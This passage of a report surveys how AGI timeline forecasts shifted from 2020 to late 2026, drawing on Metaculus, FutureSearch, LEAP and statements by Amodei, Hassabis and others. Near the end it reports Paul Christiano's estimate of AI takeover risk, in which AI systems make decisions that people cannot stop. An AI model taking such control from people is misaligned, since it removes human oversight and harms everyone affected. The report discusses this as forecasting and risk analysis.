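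Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If they were right, a twelvefold gain in individual productivity had only doubled the company's rate of progress. Either the staff greatly overestimate how much AI helps them, or something else, such as the computing power available for experiments, limits what the extra work achieves. The second possibility would weaken forecasts that use productivity uplift to estimate when AGI will arrive, since uplift could reach 20 times without progress speeding up much more.

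A doubling is also smaller than the jump that forecasters had considered a sign of runaway progress. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely a threefold acceleration was, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When asked to suppose that AI outperformed people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the experts barely changed their estimate, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters raised theirs to 18%. With so few participants the results are only suggestive, but many of the superforecasters' doubts seem to have been about whether AI would manage month-long research at all.

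Evidence from other companies is less dramatic. Naam compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. His comparison leaves out Anthropic, which has not released equally detailed figures. The strongest evidence for acceleration therefore comes from one company, while the strongest evidence against it comes from others and measures something different. Benchmark scores could rise twice as fast while the messy work inside a company changes much less.

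If the loop in the AI Futures Model is already operating, Anthropic's rate of progress should keep rising rather than settle at twice the old rate. One year of scores can't show whether this is happening, because the true rate could be anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8 times the old one. The same results fit both a one-time increase that has already finished and an acceleration that has only begun.

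## How predicted dates moved from 2020 to December 2026

In November 2026, METR's study of Anthropic led several prominent forecasters to move their predicted dates for AGI earlier. A year before, some of them had been moving their dates later. News reports of such changes often compare one group's old date with another group's new one, or a date for AGI with a date for something easier. A fair comparison needs forecasts from the same people, or at least on the same question, over several years.

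### One question since 2020

The longest record of this kind comes from Metaculus, whose users have been answering Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) since August 23, 2020. A single AI system has to meet four conditions:

- It holds up in a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound as well as text.
- It assembles a complicated model car from the instructions.
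- It averages 90% on MMLU and gets at least 75% in every subject.
- It solves 90% of a set of job-interview programming problems at the first attempt.

These terms have stayed essentially the same, so a changed definition can't explain why the median moved:

| When forecasters gave it | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 | 50 |
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | 6.5 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 |
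| January 2026 | November 2033 | 7.8 |
| Mid-March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 |

The 2020 figure comes from 80,000 Hours. The organization's later article on the swings in opinion, 80,000 Hours (2026), gives the figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026. The October figure appeared on the page of an easier question that Anthony (2020) posted, and Longterm Wiki kept a copy of the March figure.

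Nearly all of the change in predicted dates came before 2025. Since then, the median date has moved more than two years later and then partway back. In March 2026, forecasters thought AGI was just as many years away as they had at the start of 2025. These later shifts are small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty. In October 2025, the middle half of their distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

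Part of the move in 2025 came simply from the year passing without AGI. The forecaster in the invented example at the start of this report had a median of 2032. If 2027 ends without AGI, she has to remove the 8% she gave that year and scale up the rest, which moves her median to 2034. If 2028 also ends without AGI, her median moves to 2036, even though she has learned nothing else. Suppose that Metaculus forecasters gave 2025 a 5% chance and each year around their median about 2.5%. The end of 2025 would then have moved their median about a year later, a little under half of the actual change.

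A median can also move because new forecasters join. About 1,800 people have now answered the question, and 80,000 Hours suspects that the site attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. If the early forecasters were more sceptical, the drop from fifty years overstates how much individual forecasters changed their minds. The date for the easier question also moved closer. The Decoder reported that a Metaculus date for human-like AI had come about 25 years closer since early 2020, which must refer to the easier question, because the harder one did not exist until August of that year.

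### The same people at four dates

FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, tracked individuals' forecasts in *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) to rule out the possibility that predicted dates moved only because different people were forecasting. It charted people who had published at least two precise forecasts with a range of uncertainty, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Hassabis, Cotra, Todd and Erdil, along with Metaculus and its own forecast. It looked for definitions close to "most purely cognitive labor is automatable at better quality, speed, and cost than humans".

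Between 2023 and early 2025 most of them moved their dates earlier, though Tamay Besiroglu, who founded Mechanize with Erdil, did not. During 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community moved their dates later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026 everyone who revised a date moved it earlier.

The chart shows the direction of these changes more reliably than their size. FutureSearch admits that some of the definitions are a stretch, and it rounded the forecasts to four dates, so a January 2026 revision may appear under late 2025. It also left out most of the famous people in AI, who rarely give precise dates or revise the ones they give.

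It is a little suspicious that nearly all the forecasters revised their dates in the same direction. A forecaster who expects that next month she will raise her probability of AGI by 2030 should raise it today, because she already has the reason. Her revisions should therefore be hard to predict, yet the FutureSearch post describes a feeling of knowing which way the next one would go. The forecasters may have responded to the same new evidence, but they also read one another, so their revisions are not independent judgments.

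### Why dates moved later in 2025

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave forecasters an obvious reason to predict earlier dates, because the systems could do things that most had expected to take years. In 2022, the forecasting team Samotsvety gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In early 2023, it gave a 28% chance by 2030, a deadline about 12 years earlier. The HLMI survey date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

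OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, prompted another wave of early predictions in late 2024 and early 2025. Sam Altman announced that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI", Hassabis thought AGI was three to five years away, and Amodei expected "a country of geniuses" in a data center within two or three years. 80,000 Hours attributes the excitement to a hope that training on mathematics and programming would improve the models at other work. Earlier training in following instructions had carried over to almost everything users asked for, and people expected training in reasoning to do the same.

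By late 2025, the models' large gains in mathematics and code had not carried over very well to other tasks. They still could not reliably book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had made him expect AGI later, because it removed one route to sudden, rapid progress.

People also looked more closely at the gains in reasoning models, and more than two-thirds seemed to come from letting the models think for longer. Developers could increase thinking time from almost nothing to a minute, but the world did not have enough chips to increase it from one minute to a hundred for ordinary use. The obvious alternative was more reinforcement learning, but Toby Ord estimated that it might use compute only a millionth as efficiently as learning to predict text. A model may reason for hundreds of pages and learn only whether its answer was right.

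Doubts about automated AI research also grew. If improvements keep getting harder to find, a company might need a lot of help from AI just to maintain its pace. According to 80,000 Hours, the original *AI 2027* model left out this effect, and including it added one to two years to the forecast.

80,000 Hours was not confident in its explanation. AI companies have repeatedly scaled one method until the returns fell, then found another to scale. Each time, a forecaster could show that returns were falling but could not know whether the next method would work.

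### Why they moved earlier in 2026

80,000 Hours published this account in January and added a correction in February, after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex came out on the same day. Both models were much better at long programming tasks, and each company said its model had helped to build itself. A Google engineer said that Anthropic's coding tool had taken an hour to reproduce a prototype of something her team had spent a year exploring.

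Two of the arguments for later dates also proved weaker than they had seemed. Epoch AI noted that the cost of a given level of ability falls five to ten times a year, so thinking time that is too expensive at first soon becomes affordable. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 a question to pass ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, and a year later it could match the result for $11 a question. Researchers also objected to the argument about reinforcement learning. Older models almost never completed a programming task longer than about ten minutes, however long they thought, while newer ones could do tasks of several hours. Reinforcement learning had raised the limit of what models could do, an effect that a measure of efficiency does not capture.

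The shift in predictions came partly from new abilities and partly from a correction to the previous year's reasoning. 80,000 Hours thought mood also played a part, and expected opinion to change more than the technology had. It suggested that models might have become good enough to be worth using at work, which would make steady progress feel like a leap.

Later evidence was harder to attribute to mood. The mathematical results of September and October came first, then METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that all the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, their fastest-moving model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with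 the direction of the revisions but thought many people should have made them months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their faster pace.

The change reached beyond people who follow AI closely. LEAP asked 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025, and again in April and May 2026, how large AI's effects would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Because the same people answered the same question both times, changes in the panel or the wording can't explain the rise. The rise was modest, though, and 11% of respondents lowered their answers by more than a level.

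### When the target moves instead

Forecasters sometimes change what they are predicting, which makes their dates hard to compare. In 2023 Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that in two or three years a model might seem, over an hour's conversation, like a generally well-educated person. In January 2025 he again said two to three years, but for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). He had become more optimistic, because he now expected a far more capable system in the same number of years.

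Readers could make the opposite mistake with Lifland's dates. In November 2026 he wrote that his median for an AI that can take over AI research had moved from about 2030 to 2027. His January median of 2035 was for a different milestone, an AI as good as top experts at virtually everything. Comparing 2035 with 2027 would make his revision look like eight years instead of about three.

Hassabis has kept to a demanding definition, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. His dates changed while the target stayed put:

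| When Hassabis spoke | What he said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 3 to 5 years | 2028–2030 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | 2030–2035 |
| May 2026 | around 2030, possibly sooner | about 2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

The last three rows come from Tom's Guide. Exactly how his estimate changed is uncertain, because the Wall Street Journal profile behind the October figure gives his earlier estimate as three to five years, while other outlets reported longer ones. If the table is right, his predicted date moved later, then earlier again, as the Metaculus forecasters' did, and ended close to his early 2025 prediction.

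Secondhand summaries add errors. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) measures the change from a median "expert estimate" in the 2060s to the Metaculus median. The first figure resembles those from old surveys of researchers, whose estimate had moved only to 2042 by the end of 2024. The same article and ABC Money's *The AGI Timeline* (2026) both give January 2026 as the date of a Samotsvety forecast that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2041. That forecast was made in January 2023, before GPT-4, so readers would mistake it for a current one.

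### The forecasts at the end of 2026

The table gives each forecaster's test as nearly as a few words allow.

| Forecaster | Test | When given | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman | none given | September 2026 | already here |
| Elon Musk | smarter than any human | January 2026 | end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest |
| State of AI Report | none given | October 2026 | 2027 |
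| Dario Amodei | better than almost all people at almost all tasks | January 2026 | within a few years, possibly 2027 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | human level on most professional tasks | February 2026 | February to August 2027 |
| Paul Christiano | superintelligence, if nobody slows down | November 2026 | about 1 in 3 within a year |
| AI Futures Project | able to automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
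| Demis Hassabis | full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| François Chollet | learns new skills as efficiently as a person | August 2025 | about 2030 |
| Metaculus | the four conditions above | March 2026 | median September 2032 |
| Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus | can replace a human worker | 2025 | about 2035 |
| Andrej Karpathy | can do an employee's job | October 2025 | about 2035 |
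| LEAP superforecasters | 90th-percentile professional in every desk job | April–May 2026 | median 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | the same | April–May 2026 | median 2050, if before 2100 |

According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, a narrower target than AGI.

The LEAP medians leave out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive before 2100. With that included, the typical expert gives AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. The panel answered before the summer, and some members would probably give earlier dates now.

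The State of AI Report, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the ten from 2025 he counted two as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. He counts a prediction with several conditions as right only if all of them are met. Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that "AGI 2027" has no conditions. If a company announces AGI next year and half the field disagrees, nobody will be able to say whether Benaich was right.

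Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", but he gave no date for AGI (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He meant that AI systems would be making the decisions and people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. In an interview published by Patel (2026) as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down, and the risk of a takeover in that time at closer to 10% than 1%.

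In 2023 Christiano had told Patel there was a 15% chance by 2030, and a 40% chance by 2040, of AI able to build a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. The two forecasts use different tests, but his view has plainly moved a long way. He argues partly by analogy in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), saying that AI produced more mathematics in October than in the previous decade and asking what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He grants that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power for its experiments. He also says he has no quantitative model and no class of similar events to count, and that any number is someone's subjective opinion. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point to argue against basing policy on such numbers, but Christiano thinks the danger is serious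 enough to act on anyway.

Claims that AGI has already arrived need particularly careful reading. Six eminent figures, including Hinton, LeCun and Huang, did not jointly declare at a London event in November 2025 that AI had reached human level in important cognitive tasks, although ABC Money reported that they did. Huang said there was already "enough general intelligence" to build a great many useful applications, which is a claim about usefulness. LeCun said that progress would need new methods, and Hinton thought a machine that would always win a debate would come within twenty years.

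Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, made a better case in *Nature* in February 2026. They observed that nobody expects a person to match the experts in every field to be called intelligent, and argued that current models already have the breadth and depth of one capable individual. This is a defensible use of the term "artificial general intelligence". But most of the forecasters in the table are trying to predict when a system will be able to take over most people's jobs, and a system could meet the academics' standard without being able to do that.

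### What sceptics think is missing

The best-known sceptics now expect AGI sooner too. 80,000 Hours cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Marcus used to think AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, if it came at all. By 2025 both thought it was about ten years away. Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, said in August 2025 that his estimate had dropped from about ten years to about five because the newest models could adapt to some problems unlike any in their training. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave his estimate of a decade that October, before the advances of 2026.

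They most often say that models lack continual learning. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. A new employee makes mistakes, learns how the office works and is much more useful after six months, while a model starts each job with the same abilities and soon stops improving at it. Developers partly get around this by giving models notes and long documents to consult. In April 2026 Hassabis still listed continual learning as an unsolved problem. He also listed memory, because models lose track of information in long tasks, and reasoning that is reliable even on simple questions.

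A related complaint is that models learn less efficiently than people, who often pick up a skill from a few examples. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read without stopping, and later models used far more. The inefficiency matters most in work that leaves few written records for a model to learn from.

LeCun has a more fundamental objection, that systems trained mainly to predict text can't learn how the physical world behaves or plan well within it. He left Meta to found a company that is building models of the world instead. If he is right, better memory alone will not turn a language model into an AGI.

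In late 2024, Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following a new film well enough to answer questions about it and writing long programs with almost no bugs. If AI succeeds, Marcus pays $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage pays $20,000. At those odds, Marcus comes out ahead on average unless the chance of AI succeeding is above about 91%, so the bet alone doesn't show that he was confident, though it does set a deadline that outsiders can check. Marcus has also been scathing about dates he considers too early. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that he called the *AI 2027* scenario "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo".

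Many researchers share the doubts about method. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a panel's report on the future of AI research. Of 475 people who answered the panel's survey, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was not about dates, so a respondent who expected someone to solve continual learning by 2028 could have answered "unlikely" and still agreed with Hassabis. It is unclear whether respondents counted reinforcement learning for reasoning, then quite new, as a current approach.

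### Why the dates are still decades apart

Differing definitions explain some of the spread, especially the claims that AGI is already here, but they can't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and LEAP. The AI Futures Project requires AI to be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is a harder test than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. Yet the project's forecasters give about even odds that AI will pass the harder test before 2028, while the LEAP experts' median for the easier one is 2050. LEAP also requires the system to be on sale at a reasonable price and the panel to agree that it qualifies, but those conditions would hardly take twenty years to meet.

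Forecasts still differ widely even when they use the same definition. In 2022, superforecasters using the Metaculus definition gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. A year later, Samotsvety used the same definition and gave about the same chance by 2029. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts, but neither Metaculus nor AI Impacts recorded a shift close to 19 years over that period.

Commercial interest does not seem to be the main reason for the dates that leaders of AI companies predict, though it is the explanation outsiders give most readily and these leaders do raise money on the promise of AGI. If it were, their forecasts should have been the least accurate. Todd found that they were only slightly too optimistic over 18 months, while people with nothing to sell mostly underestimated progress. In 2025, Amodei and Hassabis both moved their dates later, although their companies were as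 eager for investment as ever. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and wants AI companies to slow down. Sceptics such as LeCun and Chollet also have commercial interests, since both run companies that are betting on other methods.

Money is a more plausible explanation for Musk, who predicted AGI for 2025, then for 2026, and then extended the date to 2027. People can also exaggerate for other reasons. Hassabis has acknowledged that he used some urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously.

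The choice of forecasters seems to matter more. In March 2026 the Metaculus median was 2032, and a few weeks later LEAP's superforecasters gave 2047. Metaculus users pick the questions that interest them, whereas LEAP recruits a panel and asks everyone. The tests differ, so selection can't explain the whole 15-year gap, but the Metaculus test includes a robot, which should make it harder in that respect. People who think AGI is close are more likely to spend time forecasting it. They could still be right, since they may also know more, and people who expected fast progress have usually forecast recent benchmarks more accurately.

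Forecasters also disagree about current methods, even when they agree that something is missing. Hassabis and Karpathy both say that AI systems still need the ability to learn continually, yet Hassabis expects AGI in two or three years and Karpathy said ten. Epoch AI noted that Lifland and Erdil differ mainly over how well a high benchmark score predicts an AI system's ability to do the rest of a job. Both disagreements are about how long it will take to develop an ability that nobody has yet built, which McCarthy thought nobody could estimate. Hassabis can point out that developers have quickly overcome several supposed obstacles since 2022, but Karpathy can reply that continual learning was not one of them.
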